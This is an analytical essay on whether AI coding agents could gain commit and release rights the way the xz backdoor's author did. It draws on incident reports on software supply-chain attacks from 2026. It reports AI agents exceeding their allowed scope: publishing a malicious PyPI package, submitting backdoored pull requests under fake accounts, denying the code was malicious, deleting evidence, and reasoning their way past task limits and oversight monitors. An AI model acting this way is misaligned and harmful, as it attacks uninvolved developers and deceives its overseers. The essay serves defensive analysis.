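Required review also needs a second person. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so a project with one maintainer must either leave the rule off or bypass it for nearly every change. xz was such a project when Jia Tan arrived. Once there were two maintainers, required review would have made Lasse Collin read Jia Tan's changes before rather than after they entered the main code. But it would not have exposed the part of the backdoor that was only in the release archives.

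Releases need their own control. A project can make its pipeline wait for a named person's approval before publishing, which limits an agent that can push to the default branch. But this doesn't stop someone from uploading a package by hand with a token. To prevent that, the maintainer has to keep publishing tokens off the machine where the agent runs, or configure the registry to accept uploads only from the pipeline. Hosted Codex keeps the tokens off the agent's machine by default. On a laptop, the developer has to do this herself, and tokens from past releases tend to remain there.

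The claim that agents get comparable rights by default is therefore true in one fairly common situation, when a maintainer runs Claude Code in auto mode on her own machine and her project's default branch is unprotected. Within about a day, the agent has the commit rights that took Jia Tan 14 months to win. It also has release rights if the pipeline publishes whatever reaches that branch. The claim is false for Copilot and for both forms of Codex as installed. The administrator grants Claude Code's GitHub action comparable permissions, but the agent mostly does not use their full extent.

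### Who checks the agent's work

People also checked Jia Tan's work less closely because of his reputation. Whether an agent gets the same leniency depends on which of its actions someone is supposed to check.

Users scrutinize individual commands very little. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, though that figure alone is weak evidence, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

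Anthropic was promoting auto mode with these results. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a maintainer might be more careful with her own repository. But the decline within sessions looks like the approval fatigue that consultants and researchers had warned about. This leniency differs from the kind Jia Tan earned through good work, because people who approve an agent's fiftieth command have mostly stopped reading.

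Users pay more attention to the substance of the work, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Many of them probably just want a different design, but they have at least read the plan. This matters because a harmful code change need not involve a dangerous command. An agent could add a backdoor through ordinary file edits and pushes, and the 89% is little evidence of whether the classifier would detect it.

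The same caution applies to outside tests of the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were broad failures, data theft and other safety-related threats, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use. Code review is meant to catch something closer to a patient saboteur who stays within the task.

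The amount of review that agent-written code receives is harder to measure. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. This comparison is observational, and busy developers may be more likely to choose auto mode. If auto mode does cause the increase, reviewers have about 25% more pull requests to read from those colleagues. The figure doesn't show how many of the pull requests were merged, or how many of those a person had read first.

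Counts based on public data are also biased, because they miss agents that work under their users' names. Any merge rate for "agent pull requests" therefore mainly describes the agents with the tightest permissions. It also omits the changes that local agents use commit rights to push straight to the default branch, because those never become pull requests.

At least two of the companies that Anthropic cites as examples have a person review agents' code before it is merged. Adobe uses an agent in auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers review the finished pull requests. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents run experiments overnight and have pull requests ready for review in the morning. Another company, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. When Vorwerck (2026) describes human oversight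 as a bottleneck in *Running auto mode in production*, she means approving every command in sessions that last for hours. The "in production" of the title refers to everyday use at work. The Adobe and Nuro examples are evidence that companies let agents work unattended for a long time, but not that agents merge or deploy on their own.

Those reviewers know they are reading an agent's work, but people reviewing a local agent's changes often don't, because the commits carry the developer's name. If she has maintained the project for years, her colleagues will review the agent's changes as leniently as they review hers, even though they never decided to trust an agent.

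## Agents without commit rights: the Fedora, AI Security Institute and PyPI incidents of 2026

In most repositories an agent can't act under a maintainer's name, so it has to persuade someone to merge its change or publish something under a name of its own. Three incidents in 2026 involved agents in this position. A maintainer of a Linux installer merged a wrong fix that an agent had apparently written. Another maintainer refused malicious code from an agent that a British government institute was testing. An agent in one of Anthropic's own tests uploaded a new package to PyPI, which required no one's approval.

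### A wrong fix to Fedora's installer

On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on testing Fedora, emailed the contributor Nathan Giovannini and copied two Fedora mailing lists. An unsupervised AI agent seemed to be working under Giovannini's name, with results Williamson called "kind of erratic". The fullest account is *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), by Joe Brockmeier of the Linux news site LWN.

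Giovannini had used Fedora's bug tracker since at least 2016 and had taken part in Fedora discussions since at least 2018, though he was never especially active. Williamson traced the first suspicious activity to 7 April, when someone using his account changed a bug's severity and priority for no apparent reason. From 12 May the agent regularly assigned bugs to Giovannini after sending related fixes to other projects. It also closed bug reports, sometimes with a comment that just repeated what the reporter had written. The suspicious activity had gone on for seven weeks by the time Williamson wrote.

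The fixes went to at least five projects, and some maintainers merged them. One project, part of the LXQt desktop, gives administration tools the privileges they need to change system settings, so an attacker would have good reason to want code there. The most consequential pull request went to Anaconda, the installer for Fedora and several other distributions. It was described as a fix for a bug that made installation fail, but the patch preserved a Linux kernel option that seemed unrelated to that bug.

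When a maintainer objected, the agent answered with one generated justification after another, which in Williamson's words "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". Martin Kolman, a member of the Anaconda team, remembered less of a struggle. The team had spent a lot of time reviewing what looked like the work of an eager newcomer, whose replies were a bit weird but plausible and addressed the team's questions. On either account, someone saw a problem before the merge, but the maintainers didn't hold out against the change. An agent can produce another reasonable-sounding reply with almost no effort, whereas a maintainer has to spend time reading it. Jia Tan had a similar advantage at xz, where Lasse Collin gave in to repeated insistence and accepted some additions he thought useless.

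The Anaconda team reverted the disputed fix between 27 May, when Williamson described it as merged, and 10 June, when LWN reported that Fedora had cleaned up. The fix may never have reached a release, but two related pull requests, which drew less attention, had already shipped in Anaconda 45.5, according to It's FOSS. Version 45.6 appears to have dealt with what was left. Williamson found nothing outright malicious in the activity he reviewed.

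Nobody has established who ran the agent, or why. Giovannini told Williamson that someone had compromised his credentials and that he had since regained control. Williamson had doubts, because the GitHub account Giovannini now gave as his own was an hour old, and Brockmeier reports that the new emails did not read like Giovannini's earlier ones. Williamson thought that Giovannini might be telling the truth, that he might have run the agent himself, or that an attacker might still be writing in his name. Kevin Fenzi, another Fedora contributor, removed the account from all its groups, which should have ended its power to reassign and close bugs.

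There is little sign that the Fedora account's ten-year history made reviewers more lenient with the fix they merged. The agent submitted its pull requests from separate GitHub accounts, and Kolman's team took their author for a new contributor. The old Fedora account did let the agent interfere with bug reports, and it may have made the pull requests look connected to real Fedora work.

Kolman also pointed out that the preparation for an attack like the one on xz could look very similar to this. That seems right for the first few months. But Jia Tan's early patches earned him trust because they were mostly correct. The Fedora agent made enough mistakes to attract attention within weeks, so if this was an attempt to build a reputation, it was a poor one.

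### Malicious code that people refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found an agent trying to get a pull request accepted, and the code in it was certainly malicious. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests on two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models, including 43 with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

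Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the Mythos 5 runs at nine of 43. These numbers are not a fair comparison of the two models, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort and, as The Hacker News points out, AISI's report does not establish that the two models faced matching conditions.

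That one agent worked at its attack for 34 hours, though nobody had directed it at a real project. It searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise, found a repository whose name happened to match a word from the range's theme, and from there reached a second developer. Neither developer had anything to do with the test. The agent then reasoned, wrongly, that a backdoor in software one of them maintained would eventually reach a machine inside the exercise through an update. Unlike Jia Tan, who chose a library that nearly every Linux system uses, the agent arrived at its target by coincidence.

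The agent submitted a pull request containing malicious code and created several fake accounts to win approval. One posed as a user who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. Strangers who were probably invented had also pressured the maintainer at xz, but over months. A bystander warned publicly that the code in the agent's pull request was malicious. The agent denied it, tried to remove the evidence, and went through three versions of the harmful code as people objected to each one. The maintainer closed the pull request.

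AISI credits a human maintainer with catching and refusing the code. It also mentions a member of the public who became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment, and The Hacker News gives this bystander most of the credit for stopping the attack. The difference matters because the bystander had no duty to look, and other projects may not have someone who does. In a project with as few onlookers as xz, the maintainer might have seen only the pull request and an apparent user's endorsement of it. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

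The incident also suggests what commit rights would have added. If the maintainer had merged the code, it would have compromised anyone developing the project and, through the release workflow, anyone who later downloaded an installer. An agent with commit rights could have put the same code into the main branch without a pull request, and so without the public discussion where the warning appeared. Someone might still have noticed the code afterward, but the release would not have needed a person's approval.

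AISI's test conditions made the behavior more likely. AISI had switched off the classifiers that model providers use to block cyber misuse. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. AISI does not think the prompt error explains everything, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. It saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere.

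The caveat about filters is weaker for Mythos 5. Anthropic offers the model only by invitation, but ships it without the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The invited customers do defensive security work and presumably write more careful instructions than AISI did, but they can run Mythos 5 agents without those classifiers outside the laboratory.

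### A package that nobody had to approve

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behavior and found the PyPI incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model had entered real organizations' systems. In the PyPI case, Mythos 5 had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

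The simulated company's instructions for new developers included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The agent decided to publish a malicious package under that name so that the company's machines would install it. PyPI lets anyone with an account publish under an unused name, so the agent needed no rights in anyone's project and no reviewer's approval.

The agent did need an account, and getting one took up most of the run. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the agent had settled on its plan by about action 69 and published at about action 1,400, out of 1,881. Roughly 70% of its actions fell between the decision and the first upload. Of the figures from these incidents, this one comes closest to measuring how much extra work missing permissions create for an agent. An agent running on the laptop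 of someone who already publishes to PyPI, with a token saved there, could have skipped nearly all of that work. But the work took hours of computing, whereas Jia Tan had needed 14 months to get commit rights, and it gave the agent only a package with no users.

The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware. The known victim was one of these vendors, whose scanner had access it did not need. The scanner leaked its login credentials to the agent, which used them to get into the vendor's live database.

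Anthropic says the package was public for about an hour. The journalist Hakan (2026) checked PyPI's public records for *The recent Anthropic security incident* and found that the registry quarantined the package within 18 minutes. The two figures may refer to different stages of the removal, or to different versions, since the agent published three. The same records show 19 downloads that day with pip, the standard Python installer.

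The package's name, mlflow-ui, resembled that of mlflow, a popular machine-learning tool that had about 778,000 downloads on the same day. Hakan suggests that if even 1% of those users had installed the false package, some 7,800 credentials would have been stolen, but the actual download count provides no evidence that any ordinary users installed it. The comparison is more useful for estimating what an attacker would gain from release rights. At an even rate, mlflow gets nearly 10,000 downloads in 18 minutes. A malicious release under the real name would reach fewer machines than that, because many downloads are automated and many would fetch an older version, but it would still reach far more than 19.

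### What Mythos 5 took to be real

How much these two tests show about agents acting against people's interests depends on whether Mythos 5 knew the people were real. In its first account of the PyPI incident, on 30 July, Anthropic said the model had believed the registry was part of the simulation. Anthropic also described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as people intend.

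On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model had written. It now attributes the incident to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. In a single passage of reasoning, Mythos 5 noted that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

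Several experiments support the revised view. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% that way. Anthropic also restarted the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

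An explicit statement in the output that the host was on the public internet worked better. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders about the limits of the task also worked, but only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of cases when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work had followed. That is worrying for anyone who relies on telling an agent at the start of a session to stay out of a certain repository.

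In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied AISI's own incident by restarting the agent in a simulation as it was about to submit the malicious pull request. They edited its summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even after 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

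The model often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the repository contained an instruction file for Claude, but many human developers keep such a file because they use a coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues found invalid justifications in all the models they tested, most often in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models frequently attacked even though they stated, when asked, that the attack would do harm. In Anthropic's replication of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

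These reruns begin partway through an attack, and a model that has spent hours on a plan may carry on with it. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness, which makes the reruns better evidence about whether an agent stops an attack than about whether it would start one. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also built 100 new scenarios and ran eight models through them, and models other than Mythos 5 attacked there too. All of this took place in simulations, so any model that suspected it was in one was correct.

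METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, is to review both incidents. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement giving METR an initial eight weeks and wide access to transcripts and staff, and AISI was sharing its transcripts with METR in the fall. Until METR reports, the main evidence comes from the company that made the model and the institute that ran the tests. Both had reasons to be thorough, but they were also explaining incidents in which they were involved.

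Neither found an agent with a goal of its own. Mythos 5 was trying to finish the exercise it had been given, so it was not the disloyal agent that the argument about commit rights describes. The incidents do offer some evidence of how easily a capable agent can carry out the other steps of an attack. Mythos 5 wrote harmful code without much apparent trouble, but it chose a useless target in the AISI test, and in both cases other people or systems identified its code as malicious soon after it became public. It was also hurrying to solve a puzzle and had no reason to wait for months as Jia Tan did. A patient agent might hide better, but these tests didn't measure that.

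Biased reasoning can also weaken a safeguard. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event for signs of sabotage, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed, and the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

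### Why the incidents cannot put a price on trust

| Incident | What the agent worked with | What it achieved | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedora | An account from 2016 or earlier, and separate GitHub accounts | A wrong fix merged and two related changes released | Fedora contributors noticed odd activity after about seven weeks |
| AISI test | New accounts with invented identities | Nothing merged | A bystander's warning and the maintainer's refusal |
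| PyPI | A new account and a new package | Code run on 15 systems, and access to one company's database | PyPI removed the package within about an hour |

The agent with the old account lasted longest and was the only one to get code into an existing project's release. The incidents differ in too many ways to establish that trust was the reason, though it may have been. As far as anyone knows, the Fedora agent's code was wrong but not malicious, so its reviewers had much less to find. Nobody knows which model wrote the code or what instructions it had. The agent in the AISI test was submitting malware to a different project, with different people watching. No reviewer was involved at PyPI, so that incident has no bearing on how reviewers treat strangers.

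The sample is also skewed, because each incident became public only after someone noticed it. It would miss any agent that had won a maintainer's trust undetected, and all the agents whose pull requests maintainers closed without comment. To measure how much trust helps an attacker, researchers would have to send the same change to many projects from randomly assigned accounts that differ only in their history. They could hardly do that with harmful code and maintainers who had not agreed to take part.

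Human review is the main barrier for an agent without rights, and the two incidents that involved reviewers suggest that it is much easier to refuse code that someone has shown to be harmful than code that merely seems a bit off. The maintainer in the AISI test had a public warning that the code was malicious, and held firm against several attempts and a false endorsement. The Anaconda maintainer had only doubts about a change whose author kept answering politely. A project can make review compulsory, but that does not give a tired reviewer a reason to refuse a doubtful change. Some of the groundwork for the xz backdoor consisted of such doubtful changes.

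### Accounts and reputations in bulk

If agents could earn reputations in large numbers, their lack of commit rights would matter less. Kai Gritun, the agent that offered its services to PouchDB's maintainer, is an early, small-scale example. The evidence for anything larger concerns accounts, which are much easier to get than reputations.

On 11 May 2026, AI agents created a large number of accounts on RubyGems, the public registry for the Ruby language, and uploaded hundreds of malicious packages. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) reconstruct the attack from the packages themselves. They believe the agents were internal ones at OpenAI, but they inferred this partly from similarities to another incident and had no access to the agents' reasoning. Nobody had reason to trust the new accounts, but they did not need trust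 to upload new packages. The agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys, which can let their holder publish under an existing project's name, but Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the theft succeeded.

In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found the instructions and used them. Reputation on GitHub belongs to an account, so an agent that takes over another's account could in principle inherit its good record, though the accounts in this case had none.

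The economics do favor an attacker with many agents. Agents could make the kind of programming that earned Jia Tan commit rights far cheaper. Gaining maintainers' trust might still take months on each project, but an operator could try a hundred projects at once, so failed attempts would matter much less.

Running many attempts to win maintainers' trust at once also makes them easier to connect, because finding any one of them can lead to the others. After Williamson recognized the pattern in Fedora's bug tracker, he identified a second GitHub account probably linked to the same agent and went through the related pull requests in other projects to warn their maintainers.

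## Axios and LiteLLM, 2026: release rights that were stolen

An attacker can also skip the work of building a reputation by taking over an account that already has one. In 2026 this happened once to Axios, a JavaScript library for sending requests over the internet, and twice to LiteLLM, a Python package for using many AI models through one interface. The two LiteLLM incidents, in March and October, had different causes, and nobody has shown that the same people carried out both. In all three cases the attackers published a malicious version within about two weeks of their first known step.

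### Axios: a fake company and a video call

*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces much of the post-mortem by Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios. About two weeks before 31 March, someone posing as the founder of a real company approached Saayman. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited him to a convincing Slack workspace, with what he presumes were fake profiles of the company's staff and other open-source maintainers, and then to a video call that several people seemed to attend. During the call, a message told him that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which gave the attackers remote access to the machine and, through it, his npm credentials. His account had two-factor authentication, according to Datadog Security Labs, but that helps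 much less once an attacker controls the computer the owner logs in from.

The first malicious version of Axios appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and a second followed around 01:00. Both installed a package that the attackers had first published on npm the day before. Outsiders noticed within about 40 minutes. Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity filed two reports on GitHub, but the attackers, who also controlled Saayman's GitHub account, deleted them. Another maintainer, known as DigitalBrainJS, apparently lacked the access to stop them directly. At 01:38 DigitalBrainJS proposed a change to deprecate the versions, then told the community about the deleted reports and contacted npm.

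npm removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first one appeared. Socket had flagged the malicious dependency within minutes, so most of the exposure came after that. An early warning protects only the people whose tools act on it.

### LiteLLM in March: a token taken by a security scanner

LiteLLM's build pipeline used Trivy, a program that scans software for known security flaws. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of Trivy's automation accounts to publish a malicious version of the scanner, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. LiteLLM's pipeline then downloaded that version.

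Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three reasons why the project could lose its release rights to a bad scanner: the pipeline did not pin its version of Trivy, all of its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing tokens. The scanner could therefore read tokens that only the release step needed.

TeamPCP uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and another 13 minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes both as direct uploads that bypassed the official pipeline, and the company found no malicious code in its repository. Integrity360 reports that people at FutureSearch, which uses LiteLLM, found the malware at 11:48 because a mistake in it had crashed their system. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public GitHub discussion with spam and used maintainers' accounts to close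 it.

LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is much more likely to be right, because PyPI runs the registry and because the packages would already have been gone when FutureSearch found them if LiteLLM's figure were correct. PyPI received the first of 13 reports after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and it counted more than 119,000 downloads. It estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version.

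### LiteLLM in October: a token meant for coding agents

The October attack began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to its Agent Platform, a tool for running coding agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that the exposed keys needed revoking, but nobody revoked this one, as Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 10 October, a still-unidentified attacker entered the platform with the key and copied the GitHub token its agents used.

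The agents' job was to open pull requests, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. Nobody had narrowed its permissions, so it gave control of all the company's repositories. GitHub also did not ask the token's holder for a second proof of identity before sensitive actions. That same evening, the attacker used the token to get those of two engineers with maintainer privileges. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI services.

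On 21 October the attacker tried to change the repository that controls LiteLLM's releases so that it would package code from somewhere else. The repository's strict approval rules blocked the change. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

LiteLLM had weakened another safeguard itself. Normally, when an engineer starts a release, a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office approves it. Earlier that week, to ship bug fixes faster, the company had let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the device requirement anyway.

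The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the timeline. The malicious version reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC (4:40 a.m. on the US West Coast). Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. The Docker images, ready-to-run copies of the software, stayed up for another hour while LiteLLM woke the people who had access to them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying cloud credentials stolen from users, although no organization has publicly confirmed a breach.

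### The price of stolen rights

| Incident | How the attacker got release rights | First known step to malicious release | Release to first outside alarm | Release to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Control of the lead maintainer's computer | About 2 weeks | About 40 minutes, or sooner for Socket's automated flag | 2 h 54 min |
| LiteLLM, March | Publishing token read by a poisoned scanner | 5 days | 1 h 9 min | 2 h 32 min |
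| LiteLLM, October | Owner's token taken from an agent platform | 11 days | Under 30 minutes | 1 h 43 min on PyPI; 2 h 34 min for Docker images |

Jia Tan needed 16.5 months to win release rights at xz, and the backdoored version came out nearly a year after that. The Axios attack, the slowest of these thefts, took about two weeks from first contact to malicious release. That is roughly 35 times faster, even counting only the 16.5 months Jia Tan spent gaining the rights.

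The difference in labor may be much smaller. The Axios attackers built a fake company presence and staffed a call, and The Hacker News reports that they belonged to UNC1069, a North Korean group. If five people, which is a guess, worked on this full-time for two weeks, they spent about 400 hours. That is close to the few hundred hours that Jia Tan may have needed to get commit rights. The attackers could also reuse their materials, and Saayman's post-mortem mentions similar campaigns against other maintainers. Nobody knows how many of those maintainers did not fall for the attack, or how many projects Jia Tan's operation approached.

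LiteLLM probably took less effort. In March the main effort went into compromising Trivy, and LiteLLM was one of the projects that happened to run it. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use each batch of stolen credentials to compromise more packages, so adding one more project can take almost no extra effort. But the attacker can't choose the project, and neither could a disloyal coding agent. The project can still be very valuable to an attacker, as LiteLLM was with 15 to 20 million installations a week.

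In October, the attacker needed a key that had been exposed for four and a half months. It is unknown how long the attacker took to find the key, but they had owner-level access and two engineers' tokens by the end of the day they found it.

I think this badly weakens the claim that an agent saves an attacker years. Attackers who only wanted to publish one harmful release could already do so after days or weeks of preparation, so giving an agent release rights would save them roughly that much time.

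Because he was patient, though, Jia Tan also held his rights for 11 months, chose when to use them, and could answer anyone who asked questions. The thieves' releases stayed up for no more than three hours. The October attacker did have owner-level control for 11 days before publishing anything, and LiteLLM did not notice, but in every case the attacker could keep a malicious version in circulation only briefly. Two hours can be enough for an attack that steals passwords, but not for a backdoor that someone plans to use months later.

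### Did the thefts give themselves away?

A defender of the argument can reply that stealing release rights is quick but easy to notice. A thief may log in from a strange place or publish outside the normal pipeline, and the real maintainer will object once they discover the release. An agent that has been given the rights uses the expected account in the expected way. The three incidents support this reply to very different degrees.

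The theft of release rights left the clearest traces in the Axios attack. Endor Labs notes that legitimate 1.x releases came through a verified pipeline on GitHub, while the malicious one did not. The attackers also replaced Saayman's email address in the npm record, a change Datadog Security Labs saw by comparing two versions. When the attackers deleted reports of the compromise, DigitalBrainJS warned people about the deletions too.

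But Saayman himself confirmed the compromise too late to serve as a warning, about four hours after the release, when npm had already removed it. The protest came from a colleague, and a project with a single maintainer would have had no colleague to protest. His timeline also doesn't include any alert about an unusual login.

The March attack on LiteLLM left obvious traces too. The malicious versions had no counterpart in the source code, and TeamPCP wrote "teampcp owns BerriAI" in a repository description (BerriAI is the company behind LiteLLM). The token theft was much less visible. The malicious release came five days after the scanner was poisoned, and LiteLLM learned that its tokens had been stolen only after someone used them.

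The October attack is a poor fit. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) write in *What we are changing after October 21* that the company's "own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version. One engineer's account started the release and another's approved it, as the rules then required. To outsiders, it would have looked much like any other LiteLLM release, but the company could have seen that someone had overridden the repository's protections, redirected the release process and later deleted records of the release. The first of these changes came about 90 minutes before publication, but it was the middle of the night, and nobody acted on it. Jensen and Wang believe the attacker used the engineers' accounts partly to be less conspicuous in the logs.

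Theft tends to leave traces, but they help only if someone is looking for them or a tool responds automatically. They also weren't always how the attacks were discovered. Socket flagged the malicious dependency in the Axios case, and the March malware crashed a user's system. Both would have happened in the same way if an agent had published the same code with its maintainer's full permission. Granted rights hide a break-in, but not malware that steals passwords as soon as someone installs it.

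### What an agent would have saved

In the case of LiteLLM's Agent Platform, the October attacker stole rights that the company had given to its agents. If one of those agents had been disloyal and able to read the token it was using, it would have had owner-level access from the start, more than Jia Tan ever had at xz, without having to find a leaked key.

With the owner's token, an agent would have skipped the break-in but very little of what followed. It would still have had trouble acting "in the expected way", because the agents were there to open pull requests. An agent that switched off approval rules and redirected a release would have behaved as strangely as the thief did and left the same log entries. To publish without changing the release rules, it would also have needed the two engineers' accounts.

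The reply is much stronger for an agent whose normal work includes releases. Suppose a maintainer asks the agent on her laptop to fix a few bugs and publish a new version, and the agent also adds harmful code. The release comes from her account, through her pipeline, on the day she wanted it, so she has no reason to object. Only the code could expose the agent, and that might take a long time if the change is subtle. None of the thieves had this advantage, and Jia Tan needed well over a year to get it.

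For now, the better-supported danger is that other people can steal the rights granted to honest agents. LiteLLM's agents did nothing wrong in October. If the stolen token had only allowed proposing changes, the thief would still have needed someone to merge the malicious code, the step where the agent in the AI Security Institute's test got stuck. Some risk would have remained, because pipelines that run on proposed changes can also expose secrets.

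LiteLLM had also improved its defenses after March. It adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which gives the project's pipeline a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. This seems to have made an attack harder. One publishing token was enough in March, while the October attacker used an owner's token and two engineers' tokens. But because the protection works by making the pipeline the normal way to publish, it does least to stop anyone already allowed to use the pipeline, including an agent that a maintainer has told to make releases.

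## TanStack, 2026: malicious packages with valid signatures and provenance

On 11 May 2026, an attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. TanStack was already using short-lived publishing credentials of the kind LiteLLM adopted after March. All 84 versions came from TanStack's own pipeline and had valid attestations.

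### Signatures, attestations and trusted publishing

A signature is valid only for the exact file that the key's holder signed, and changing a single byte invalidates it. Jia Tan's signatures on xz releases were valid in this sense. A valid signature is of little use to someone who doesn't know whose key made it or whether that key has been stolen. Sigstore, a public signing service, reduces both problems. It binds a short-lived key to an identity the signer already has and records the signature in a public log (*Agentic process evidence*, 2026). For a package, that identity is usually a build pipeline.

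A provenance attestation adds a signed statement about the file's origin. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* lists an attestation's main contents, and the table gives their values for TanStack's malicious packages.

| Field | Value for the malicious packages | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One package version, such as @tanstack/history 1.161.9 | Which file is this about? |
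| Repository | TanStack/router | Which project's source went into the build? |
| Commit | The commit that started the pipeline | Which version of that source? |
| Pipeline and branch | The release pipeline, on the main branch | Which process built it, and from where? |
| Builder | A machine hosted by GitHub | Who ran the build? |
| Log date | 11 May 2026 | When did the record become public? |

As far as anyone has reported, all of these answers were correct. No field records whether a person read the code or whether the code does what the project intended. The recorded commit may also not be the one that produced the package. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found pipelines that modify the source, commit the change and then publish, so the attestation records the commit that started the run.

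Trusted publishing, by contrast, determines whether the registry accepts an upload. A maintainer tells npm which repository and which pipeline file may publish a package. When that pipeline runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a permission to publish that expires within minutes, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026). This is an improvement, because stolen long-lived credentials were the root cause of the Shai-Hulud worm, one of the larger attacks in *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*. npm also generates provenance automatically for packages published this way, so people tend to treat the two as one safeguard. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) distinguishes trusted publishing, which controls who may publish, from provenance, which is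 a record of the build.

### A test job that could reach the release

TanStack's pipeline had one job that tested outsiders' pull requests and another that published releases, and the two shared a store of saved files. The test job ran outsiders' code with too much trust. Its author had given it read-only permissions to keep it harmless, but those did not cover the shared store, so the attacker's code could save files there. When a maintainer merged an ordinary fix that evening, the release job loaded those files, and the code in them used the job's short-lived identity to publish the malicious packages. Nobody had merged the attacker's pull request, and the attacker had not stolen any npm token.

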